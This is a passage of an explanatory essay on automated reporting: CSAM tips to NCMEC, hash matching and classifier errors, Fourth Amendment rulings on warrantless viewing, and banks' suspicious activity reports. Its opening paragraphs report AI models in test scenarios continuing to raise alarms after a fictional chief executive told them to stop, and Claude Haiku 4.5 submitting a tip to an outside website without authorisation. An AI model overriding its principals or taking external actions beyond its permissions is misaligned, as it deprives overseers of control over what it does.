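Later models have shown related behaviour in simulations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in July on a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. It also helped an employee blow the whistle, though the employee, rather than Claude, took the concern outside the company. Researchers build such scenarios to provoke a reaction, so they don't show how often similar behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

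Anthropic also reserves that step for people. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants the model to behave. It tells Claude to essentially rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, refuse to help, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has provided. Anthropic argues that the model's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. The company accepts that such reporting could be right in principle.

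The rule might not have prevented the Philadelphia tip. It applies when a model believes it has found wrongdoing and is considering whether to tell someone, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had found nothing and was filling in a form as an exercise. Preventing that kind of submission requires a control on the action itself, such as software that blocks submissions to outside websites until a person approves them. Anthropic says it has since built tools that blocked every case in its report in testing. It also says it has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

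## Automated reports of child sexual abuse material

Van Dort modelled her proposed duty to report threats on an existing American law. Under that law, a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The law does not require companies to search for the material, but many scan what their users upload. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. The total works out to about 58,000 reports a day, whereas OpenAI refers about two users a day to the police. At the CyberTipline's volume, a report can go through much of the process before a person looks at the file.

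### From an upload to a detective

*United States v. Johnson* (Pan, 2026), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, concerns Stephen Johnson, who uploaded more than 200 abuse videos to his Google Drive account in 2020. Google's matching software flagged the files and sent nineteen reports to NCMEC without an employee opening any of the files. NCMEC's computers ran a preliminary investigation, also without human involvement, and forwarded the results to a task force in Northern Virginia that handles internet crimes against children. The task force passed the case to the Washington police, where Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the videos in December. Those videos did show child sexual abuse. A jury later convicted Johnson, and the judge sentenced him to 90 months in prison.

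NCMEC tries to work out where the user or the child is, and sorts the reports for the police. It calls a report a "referral" if it has enough information to act on, and calls the rest "informational", including those about viral images that companies have reported many times. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the total it received, so the share of each is unclear. About 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, and 1.9 million went to American states. NCMEC marked some 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

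Police can take far longer to act on a report than software takes to make one. Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, describes an account that Google reported in September 2019, three days after someone uploaded 156 files to it. NCMEC traced the internet address to Bedford County, Virginia, where the sheriff's office left the report untouched for about six months and then found that the household was in Chesapeake. In October 2020, Chesapeake police searched the home of a couple with children aged 8 and 13. They seized ten devices and found nothing. The couple's 21-year-old son had moved to North Carolina, where officers eventually found more than a thousand abuse images and videos in his flat. The tip would count as correct in a calculation of precision, but it led police to search the home of four people who had done nothing wrong.

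### Known files and new ones

An exact hash changes if anyone alters the file at all, so two different files almost never match. Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, collects the estimates that American courts have relied on, which put the chance of a coincidental match below one in a billion. But exact matching misses copies that someone has cropped or compressed. Google's tool for videos therefore also flags slightly modified versions, and longer videos that contain a known clip. A tool that allows for more differences catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent look-alikes.

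Matching also depends on the people who review the original files, because if they mislabel a file, the software will repeat the mistake for everyone who has a copy. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list of 12.1 million that they share with companies. Google keeps its own list, and Thacker noted that the court had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were.

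A classifier can find abuse images that nobody has catalogued, which matter most when a child is still being abused. But it classifies a picture by its content, and an innocent picture can closely resemble a criminal one.

| Method | What it finds | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical copies of a listed file | A file that someone listed by mistake | A copy with one altered pixel |
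| Tolerant hash | Edited copies as well | A different picture that looks similar | A heavily edited copy |
| Classifier | New images, videos or messages | A medical photograph, or a survivor's account of abuse | Abuse unlike the examples it learned from |

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022, identified him only as Mark. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to study before a video appointment. Mark took them with his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account.

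A classifier had flagged the photographs, and Google's procedure was for a human moderator to confirm such a flag before the company reported it. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. After Google's report, the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including Mark's searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He could not reach Mark because Mark's email address and phone number had both belonged to the Google account. Mark sent Google the police report and asked for his account back. Google refused, also citing an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

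A human moderator reviewed this case but saw the same images as the classifier, not the nurse's request or the prescription. The detective had that evidence and reached the right conclusion, though only after gaining access to all of Mark's digital records. Companies have a reason not to question parents before reporting them, since an abusive parent could use the warning to destroy evidence. That reason no longer applied by the time Mark sent in the police report, so Google could have reopened his account then without tipping off anyone.

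### The price of staying silent

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, the law on these reports, a very large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Reporting something innocent carries no comparable penalty, and a related section shields companies from most lawsuits over their reports. This gives companies an incentive to over-report, as fines could under a duty to report threats. The duty in § 2258A covers "apparent" violations, which Thacker reads as including debatable ones.

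The law requires a company to report what it finds, but the company largely chooses what information to include and need not have anyone open the file. The easiest way to comply is to send many reports that contain little information. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened.

Congress widened the reporting duty in 2024 through the REPORT Act, which added the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC sees this as a more realistic picture of the crime. It may well be right, because companies previously didn't have to report trafficking they noticed. But nervous compliance departments could produce the same rise by passing on every doubtful message, and a count of reports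 isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that its figures measure neither how common a crime is nor how many cases the police opened.

### 1.1 million reports from one company

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The *New York Times* published the figure for the first half of 2025, 485,000, under a headline saying that AI-generated images were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. The following January, Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) revealed that Amazon had been scanning material collected to train its AI models.

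The confusion arose because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Companies tick it whether they are reporting an image that AI made, a user's request to make one, or an old photograph found in training data. At least 78% of the reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material. By then, the press release for a Senate bill had cited the newspaper's article.

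Most of Amazon's reports turned out not to involve abuse material. The company had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing any. When people later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from 2025, Amazon found that 99.60% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest, which made up about one in twenty of all the reports NCMEC received that year.

Software does not have to be especially bad to have a precision of 0.4%. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one in 1,800 and correctly flagged about one in 460,000.

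These mistakes led to no arrests, because the files came from the public web and the reports named no suspect. The burden fell on NCMEC. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026, and that the reports had included neither the file nor its hash. Both accounts can be true, because Amazon could have warned NCMEC about the missing information without telling it that nearly all the reports would be wrong.

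Amazon was more careful with its customers. Employees verify each match on Amazon Photos, its storage service, where a mistake could send the police to someone's home. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. It would have been better to also check a few hundred of the training-data matches before sending a million. At a precision of 0.4%, a random sample of 500 would have contained about two real cases, and someone would surely have questioned the results.

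NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the reports that did not come from Amazon.

| What the other AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing prompts to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without prompts | 145,000 |
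| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

The checkbox inflated the published total of reports about AI-made material, but companies also failed to label most of the AI-made files they sent. Between 2023 and 2025 companies labelled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 in the reports they received.

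### Tips that officers called "trash"

Companies can also overwhelm the police with accurate reports. New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023 over child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and a jury heard the case in early 2026. Meta's services sent NCMEC roughly 30 million of the 36 million reports it received in 2023. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, testified that she wrote to Meta that year to say its reports lacked credibility with the police (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). About two thirds of the country's task force units were declining Meta's tips.

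McNulty described two defects in Meta's reports. Meta kept reporting the same viral images and memes, which people often share out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. It also reported hacked accounts in a way that identified only the original owner, so investigators pursued a victim of hacking and could go no further. In both situations the software could identify the file correctly, but a hash match doesn't show who uploaded it or why.

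New Mexico officials called many of the tips "trash". In reply, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting, according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). The law does explain some of the volume, because a meme that meets the legal definition is still illegal and Meta has to report it every time it appears. But the law doesn't stop a company from ticking the form's box for a probable meme, or from mentioning that somebody seems to have taken over the account. McNulty said that some of these problems had gone on for years, and that Meta's reports had improved over the last two.

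When over-reporting leads a task force to decline all of a company's tips, the task force also misses the urgent ones. These false negatives do not appear in the company's statistics.

### Whether the police may open the file

When an employee looks at a file before reporting it, the police get a better tip and a legal advantage. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government and generally requires a warrant, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private-search rule, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further.

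In the leading case, *Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called a federal agent, who looked for himself. The Supreme Court allowed this because there was "a virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter* (1980), someone who received a package of films by mistake read the labels but did not watch the films. The Court held that the government had gone beyond that search by viewing them. A detective who opens a video that a Google employee has already watched is in the same position as the agent in *Jacobsen*. The dispute is over whether the same reasoning applies when only software has compared the hashes.

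NCMEC has to follow the same rule because a federal appeals court held in *Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC is part of the government or acts as its agent. AOL's software had found a match for one email attachment, and NCMEC had opened the email and viewed three other attachments as well. The ruling also limits the advice NCMEC can give. If it told companies what to look for, their voluntary scans could become warrantless government searches, so NCMEC has been reluctant to put good practice in writing.

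The appeals courts now disagree over files that no employee has viewed.

| Court | Case | Can the police open the file without a warrant after an exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |
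| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Undecided |

Newsom, who wrote the Eleventh Circuit's opinion, argues that an exact hash is the file's content in another form, because a computer calculates it from every bit of the image. A Google employee had already viewed and classified that image, so he reasons that an officer who opens an identical copy learns nothing important. In his view, it matters which files the company examined, not how thoroughly it examined them.

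On the other side, Berzon (2021), in *United States v. Wilson*, began by warning against extending old precedents uncritically to new technology. The Ninth Circuit and the courts that agree with it treat a file as a closed container until somebody opens it, and a hash as something like the label on a film box. They also regard Fourth Amendment rights as personal. They reason that when a Google employee viewed the image in one user's account, the employee searched that user's file and did not reduce the privacy of a later user whose file matched it. Newsom replies that the match itself ties the image to the later user.

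Newsom has the better argument about accuracy, at least for exact matches. But the opposing argument doesn't really depend on accuracy, because officers ordinarily need a warrant to open a desk drawer in someone's home even when they are certain there is a gun inside.

His argument is much weaker for inexact matches. Pan noted that Google's video tool also flags modified clips. She knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and declined to be the first. Amazon's million false positives also came from matching against known material, with a loose threshold. A judge who hears that hash matching errs less than once in a billion comparisons should ask whether the witness means exact or inexact matching.

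Wisconsin's Supreme Court was less troubled by this in a case about a Snapchat user. It held that the police needed no warrant and said that it wouldn't matter if the matching software were unreliable, Courthouse News reports. The court repeated a statement from *Miller* that the police may re-examine an item even if the private party was wrong about its legality. That makes more sense when an employee has seen a picture and misjudged it than when nobody has seen the picture and the software may have flagged the wrong one.

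A separate argument could make this dispute irrelevant by letting the police open a file whether or not an employee had looked at it first. In May 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled in *United States v. Blocker* (Easterbrook, 2026) on files that a customer had stored with Dropbox. According to his lawyers, the court held that he gave up his Fourth Amendment rights in the files by accepting terms of service that let the company review and disclose them. Thacker had rejected a similar argument about Google's privacy policy two months earlier. In October, *Blocker v. United States, Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The petition relies on *Chatrie v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), which held that the police had conducted a search when they acquired a suspect's location data from Google.

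Defendants have gained little from these rulings so far. Wilson won his appeal, but the Fourth Circuit upheld Lowers's conviction because too much had happened between the illegal search and the discovery of the evidence. The Second Circuit also let the evidence stand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024). In Johnson's case, the detective asked for a warrant to view the files after opening a few. The magistrate judge agreed that he had sufficient grounds but refused to sign the warrant, believing he didn't need one. The appeals court held that the detective could rely on that advice.

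A warrant is also a rather weak check on the software, because the judge reads an affidavit about the match and does not normally see the file. It protects privacy better than it catches mistakes. Warrants also take time. If one in ten of the 1.9 million reports that reached American states in 2025 needed a warrant, and each warrant took an officer two hours, the paperwork would occupy about 200 officers for a year.

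### Who should look, and when

Companies could avoid most warrant disputes by having an employee open every file, but employees would then see the same pictures repeatedly, because they circulate for decades. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over the past 20 years. Viewing each for five seconds would take a reviewer about a year of full-time work, and the reviewer would learn nothing after the first few. Each viewing also exposes the child to another stranger. The work harms reviewers too, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said that it had damaged their mental health. NCMEC uses hash matching partly to spare its staff from seeing the same images again, which leaves them more time for new ones.

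Delay is a less convincing objection to review. In the Lowers case, a Google employee opened 31 of the 156 files and found apparent abuse material in every one, and the company still reported within three days. If the employee picked those files at random, probably no more than about one in ten of the others was included by mistake. The six-month wait came later, in the sheriff's office. The detective could have avoided the constitutional problem by starting with the 31 files the report identified as viewed, but she opened at least three of the others instead.

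A sensible rule would let software report exact matches to a carefully checked list, with a person reviewing a sample of them, and would require a person to review anything flagged by a classifier or a loose match before it is reported. If a new image suggests that a child is in immediate danger, the company could report it at once, mark the file as unviewed and have someone review it within hours. None of this would have saved Mark from a report, because a moderator who saw only his photographs might still have passed them on. He needed an appeal that considered what the police had found.

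*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, police forces and child-protection groups. Many of them considered the CyberTipline enormously valuable. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is deciding which reports to investigate. An officer may have two reports that each describe one person uploading one image. Investigating one would lead nowhere, while investigating the other would reveal that the uploader is abusing a child, but nothing in the reports shows which is which.

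The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recommends that companies assign engineers to fill in the reporting form properly, especially the user's location, the time of the incident and the file itself. An organisation other than NCMEC should publish a list of the most useful fields, which would avoid the problem that *Ackerman* created. Congress should give NCMEC more money for technical staff and make companies preserve reported material for at least 180 days, and preferably a year. Companies then had to preserve it for only 90 days, and had often deleted the evidence by the time an investigator asked for it. The paper also recommends that the Supreme Court settle the warrant question.

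Within weeks, Congress extended the preservation period to a year through the REPORT Act, which was already on its way through the legislature. NCMEC issued guidelines for companies on the new categories of report, and told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting systems. It also publishes the names of companies whose reports most often lack a usable location. NCMEC says that three of the twelve companies on the 2025 list, Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, improved significantly in early 2026. This is some evidence that public embarrassment leads companies to improve their reports, and publishing the list costs almost nothing.

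The researchers also wanted NCMEC and the task forces to study how reports relate to arrests and to the children police identify. NCMEC's main report for 2025 gives the number of files, removal notices and referrals, but not how many reports led to an arrest or how many, like the one about Mark, concerned someone who had committed no crime.

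## Bank reports of suspicious transactions

American banks have had to report on their customers since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Like NCMEC, they learn little about what happens to most of their reports. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Most countries have a similar agency, called a financial intelligence unit. Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for the 2025 calendar year, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million. The two totals cover different periods and probably different sets of firms.

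### From an alert to the financial intelligence unit

A bank's monitoring software checks transactions against a set of rules. One rule might detect money that leaves an account within hours of arriving, and another might detect a customer whose transfers suddenly grow. A match produces a flag, which banks call an alert.

In EY's (2018) survey of mostly European operations, nearly nine in ten firms sent alerts first to generalists, who gathered information and dismissed obvious false alarms. Specialists then investigated whatever still looked suspicious. Two thirds of all investigators worked on the first review. At about half the firms, each alert concerned a single account, so an analyst could easily miss an innocent explanation in the customer's other accounts.

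If the specialist is still suspicious, the bank sends FinCEN a form with the customer's details, the transactions and a narrative of what looked wrong. The legal threshold is low. According to guidance from FinCEN (2025), a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer designed them to evade reporting rules. The bank has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report goes into a database that 464 agencies can search, but it may be years before an investigator searches for the customer's name.

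An American bank can usually let a payment go through and report it afterwards. A British bank that suspects it is holding criminal money can commit an offence by moving it, so it asks the National Crime Agency for consent first. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and the bank can assume consent if it hears nothing by then. A refusal blocks the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend that by up to 186 days while investigators look for grounds to seize the money. The British procedure gives an official the chance to stop a payment before it happens, but a mistaken suspicion does much more harm to the customer, who may miss a rent payment while the bank cannot legally tell them about the report.

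### Where the 95% figure comes from

Articles about anti-money-laundering software often state that 95% of alerts are false positives, and Retail Banker International presents the number as an industry estimate. Furst's guest post on a software vendor's website, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes an older range of 90% to 95% to the accounting firm PwC. A PwC process chart (2019) shows how the industry uses the term: an analyst investigates an alert, and if it does not seem suspicious, the bank treats it as a false positive and does no further work.

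The figure therefore measures how often analysts decide not to report. It can't show how many of the customers were innocent, because the bank stops investigating once the analyst clears the alert. The false positives include any launderer whose plausible invoice satisfied the analyst, and omit honest customers whom the bank reported.

The closest thing to a count behind the estimate comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. The 19 banks in the survey had 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, according to American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering?* That is one report for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of alerts produced no report, but the real share is probably lower because several alerts can feed one report. A paper published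 by Swift, the interbank messaging network, puts false positives between 70% and 95% and warns that the data are hard to collate.

EY's survey breaks the outcomes down by type of business. Only about 19 firms seem to have answered, judging from the percentages, so the numbers are rough, but they vary too much between types for a single figure to describe them.

| What became of the average alert | Retail banking | Corporate banking | Wealth management | Financial markets |
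|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank filed a report | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Worth investigating, but no report | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Data error | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Not worth raising | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

Some of these false positives are easy to fix, such as the 15% of corporate alerts that came from data errors, which require better records rather than a better model. The alerts in the second row worked as intended, because someone had a good reason to look even though the bank filed no report.

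### How often investigators use the reports

According to FinCEN's statistics on the value of its database, 88.6% of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened in the 2025 fiscal year had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report of some kind. Among the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime, 38.8% had a link to a report. Both figures are shares of investigations. They don't measure the share of reports that lead to an investigation, which a customer would want to know and which could be far lower.

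According to the same document, subjects in the five FBI programmes it lists appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or roughly 0.4% of the 4.8 million. The share of reports that help any agency must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies use the database and a report can become useful years later.

According to American Banker, law enforcement followed up on only 4% of the reports filed by the 19 large banks. That figure probably understates how often reports are used, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank, and they and other officials ran 63.9 million searches in 2025. Swift's paper says under 10% of reports are immediately useful. About 1,400 people answered FinCEN's user survey, and 91% of those who search the data found it valuable, although FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. GAO, Congress's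 auditor, has urged federal agencies to develop a consistent way to track the outcomes of their work against illicit finance.

None of these figures measures precision, because investigators may never open an accurate report and may spend a week on a mistaken one. Measuring precision would require investigating every report in a random sample, including those that nobody had thought worth reading.

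### Secret reports and immune filers

American law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported it, so a customer may never learn of the report, whereas Mark, the father whom Google reported, knew that he had lost his account and eventually received a police report that cleared him. The same law protects the bank from lawsuits for making the report and for not telling the customer about it. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to be protected.

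The secrecy has sensible purposes. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators on 2 September, explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. Immunity is useful too, since few banks would report a rich and litigious customer without it. But together, secrecy and immunity stop the people who would normally expose a mistake from doing so. The customer could explain where the cash came from but doesn't know about the report. An investigator who finds that the money was clean need not tell the bank, which goes on treating the customer as a suspect.

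Banks have often told customers less than the law allows. The September statement confirms that they may discuss the underlying transactions, ask about the source of funds, and tell a customer that an account was restricted or closed because of suspected fraud, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) describes the statement as an attempt to clear up unnecessary confusion. It should help some customers, because someone who learns that a cheque raised the suspicion can produce the invoice for it. But the statement doesn't require banks to explain anything, and a customer who persuades the bank to reopen an account still can't ask anyone to correct the report.

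### Defensive filing and closed accounts

A bank risks a large penalty if it fails to report a launderer, but loses only its staff's time if it reports an innocent customer. Banks therefore have the same reason to over-report as the technology companies, and they face larger penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in the 2025 fiscal year. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

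Baer (2017), in *Greg Baer Testimony*, told Congress that the enforcement climate pushed banks' compliance staff to raise and report as many alerts as they could. These defensive reports protect the bank and its examiners if a customer later turns out to be a criminal. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, he complained that examiners grade banks on things they can count, such as alerts and reports, rather than on whether the reports helped to catch anyone. Baer spoke for large banks, which would like to do less of this work, but the size of the fines makes his complaint plausible.

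Banks must report licensed cannabis shops simply for being customers, because many American states allow the trade but federal law does not. About 80% of cannabis reports acknowledge such a business without flagging anything suspicious, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Another 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship.

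Closing an account can also be the cheapest way for a bank to deal with an ordinary customer who keeps setting off alerts. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, this became an expectation that banks would review the customer again after each report. A Bank Policy Institute survey of 15 large banks (2024) found that a report takes 21.41 hours of staff time, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours, which SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* cites. By the banks' figure, four reports a year on one customer would take about 86 hours. Few personal accounts earn a bank enough to cover that work, even if the customer has a good explanation but has not been asked for it. FinCEN's annual review counts reports, searches and convictions but gives no figure for accounts closed after a report.

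### What the Treasury has changed

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators answered four common questions, each time telling banks that they may do less. Banks do not have to report cash transactions near $10,000 unless they have reason to suspect evasion. They do not have to separately review a customer after filing, and the 90-day cycle is optional. They also do not have to document a decision not to file. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible, said in a FinCEN press release (2025) that the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

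In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change, rewriting the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes so that banks could concentrate on riskier customers. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The Federal Reserve followed in July with a matching proposal to focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. In late October, Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) described the overhaul as still proposed and reported debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

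These reforms reduce what a bank risks by missing a minor case, which should make it less quick to report customers and give it less reason to close nuisance accounts. They still don't penalize a bank for reporting an innocent person. Relaxing the paperwork saves hours of work on trivial alerts, but a bank that doesn't record why an analyst cleared an alert can't later check whether the reason was good.

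### Software that clears alerts and writes reports

Banks have been automating the first review for years. In EY's survey, 74% of firms were investing or planning to invest in "secondary analytics", which score alerts from the main system or close them without an analyst. Early automation did not always save labour. The Dutch bank ING used machine learning to filter out false alerts but still had to hire more people for its customer checks after a €775 million settlement, according to Financial Advisor's *The One Job in Banking the Robots Can't Take*.

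HSBC has since said that a monitoring system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much financial crime as its older rules did, with 60% fewer false positives. Both companies have an interest in the result, and independent evidence is more limited. *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (Jullum et al., 2020) used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and found that its model identified reportable transactions better than the bank's existing approach, and that leaving cleared alerts out of the training data could make a model worse.

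Models of this kind are usually trained on analysts' past decisions, because banks rarely find out who was laundering money. They therefore predict what an analyst would report. If analysts have been filing defensively, an accurate model will reproduce that pattern faster, and "fewer false positives" will mean fewer alerts that analysts would have cleared.

A bank can estimate how many reports it misses by closing alerts automatically if it sends a random sample of the closed alerts to analysts who don't know how the software classified them. If the analysts review 300 and none deserves a report, the bank can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the closed alerts do. At a bank whose software closes 500,000 alerts a year, that still allows for up to 5,000 missed reports, which is a lot compared with the roughly 34,000 that the 19 banks in the 2018 study each filed on average. A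 large bank would therefore need a sample of several thousand to get a more precise estimate.

Language models are well suited to drafting suspicious activity reports (SARs) because they can turn transaction records and an analyst's notes into a clear narrative in seconds. Few published studies measure whether these drafts, or reports written by people, help investigators. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* criticizes banks and examiners for judging a report's quality when the bank files it, by features such as clear writing and properly ticked boxes. Language models are very good at both, so they could raise quality scores without making reports more accurate. Fluent writing can also make a weak suspicion look strong. A fairer test would give investigators drafts by people and by software without saying which was which, and count the factual errors and the reports worth pursuing.

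### Filing without an analyst

Structuring, or splitting up cash transactions to avoid the report that a bank must file on any above $10,000, is the best candidate for fully automatic reporting. In 2019 a bank asked its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), whether software could write and file reports of suspected structuring from an alert alone. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) allowed this, with conditions. An analyst must take over if the customer has set off any other kind of alert, has been the subject of an earlier report, or has sent or received wires involving certain high-risk countries around the same time. Another alert within 90 days or a request from the police also triggers a manual investigation. The bank reviews a sample of the reports after filing.

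The OCC reasoned that structuring takes less judgement to spot than other kinds of money laundering, because software can detect it from the amounts and dates of transactions. Automating these reports would get information to police sooner and free analysts for complicated cases. Each report takes 21 hours, so even a modest number of automatic filings would save analysts a lot of time.

But structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which software can't determine from amounts and dates alone. A grocer whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises may bank $9,000 every other day for years. The 2025 guidance says that this pattern alone does not require a report, although a footnote leaves the OCC's letter in effect. The letter notes that a manual investigation can rebut the suspicion, but automation removes that step. Sampling doesn't replace it, because the bank checks whether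 its reports are missing information, not whether the customers had an innocent explanation.

Such mistakes have hurt people. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of 278 structuring investigations that had led to seizures. In 91% of them, the money appeared to come from a legal source. Congress restricted these seizures in July 2019, shortly before the OCC wrote its letter, so a mistaken structuring report is now less likely to cost an innocent customer their money.

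Whether software should file reports without human review depends mostly on what a report leads to. Suppose that an unnecessary database entry does 1 unit of harm and a missed launderer does 20. Reporting is then justified when the probability of laundering is above about 5%, and a well-designed rule for detecting structuring might meet that threshold without human review. If each report also makes the bank more likely to close the account, and a wrongful closure does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 50%. The same alert could therefore be strong enough to justify an automatic report but far too weak to justify closing the account.

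Automatic filing is therefore defensible for patterns that the software can fully observe, if the bank marks the report as not reviewed by a person and doesn't count it as a reason to close the account. Banks already send FinCEN 21.5 million reports a year on large cash transactions, which are factual records and contain no accusation. An unreviewed structuring report is closer to these than to a report of an analyst's considered suspicion. The OCC left open whether automatic reports qualify for immunity from lawsuits. FinCEN could limit this immunity to banks that regularly investigate a random sample of their automatic reports and record how many customers had an innocent explanation.

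Analysts should continue to decide cases that depend on whether a transaction has a reasonable explanation. One American reporting category covers transactions for which the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the facts, and software can't establish that from a payment record. An analyst can call the customer and ask what the money was for. The September 2026 statement confirms that this is allowed.

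Article 76 of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, makes a similar distinction. Banks may use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions about customers, but some decisions require "meaningful human intervention", including refusing a new customer, ending a relationship and changing how closely the bank checks someone. The article does not list filing a report among these decisions. Customers may ask for an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report.

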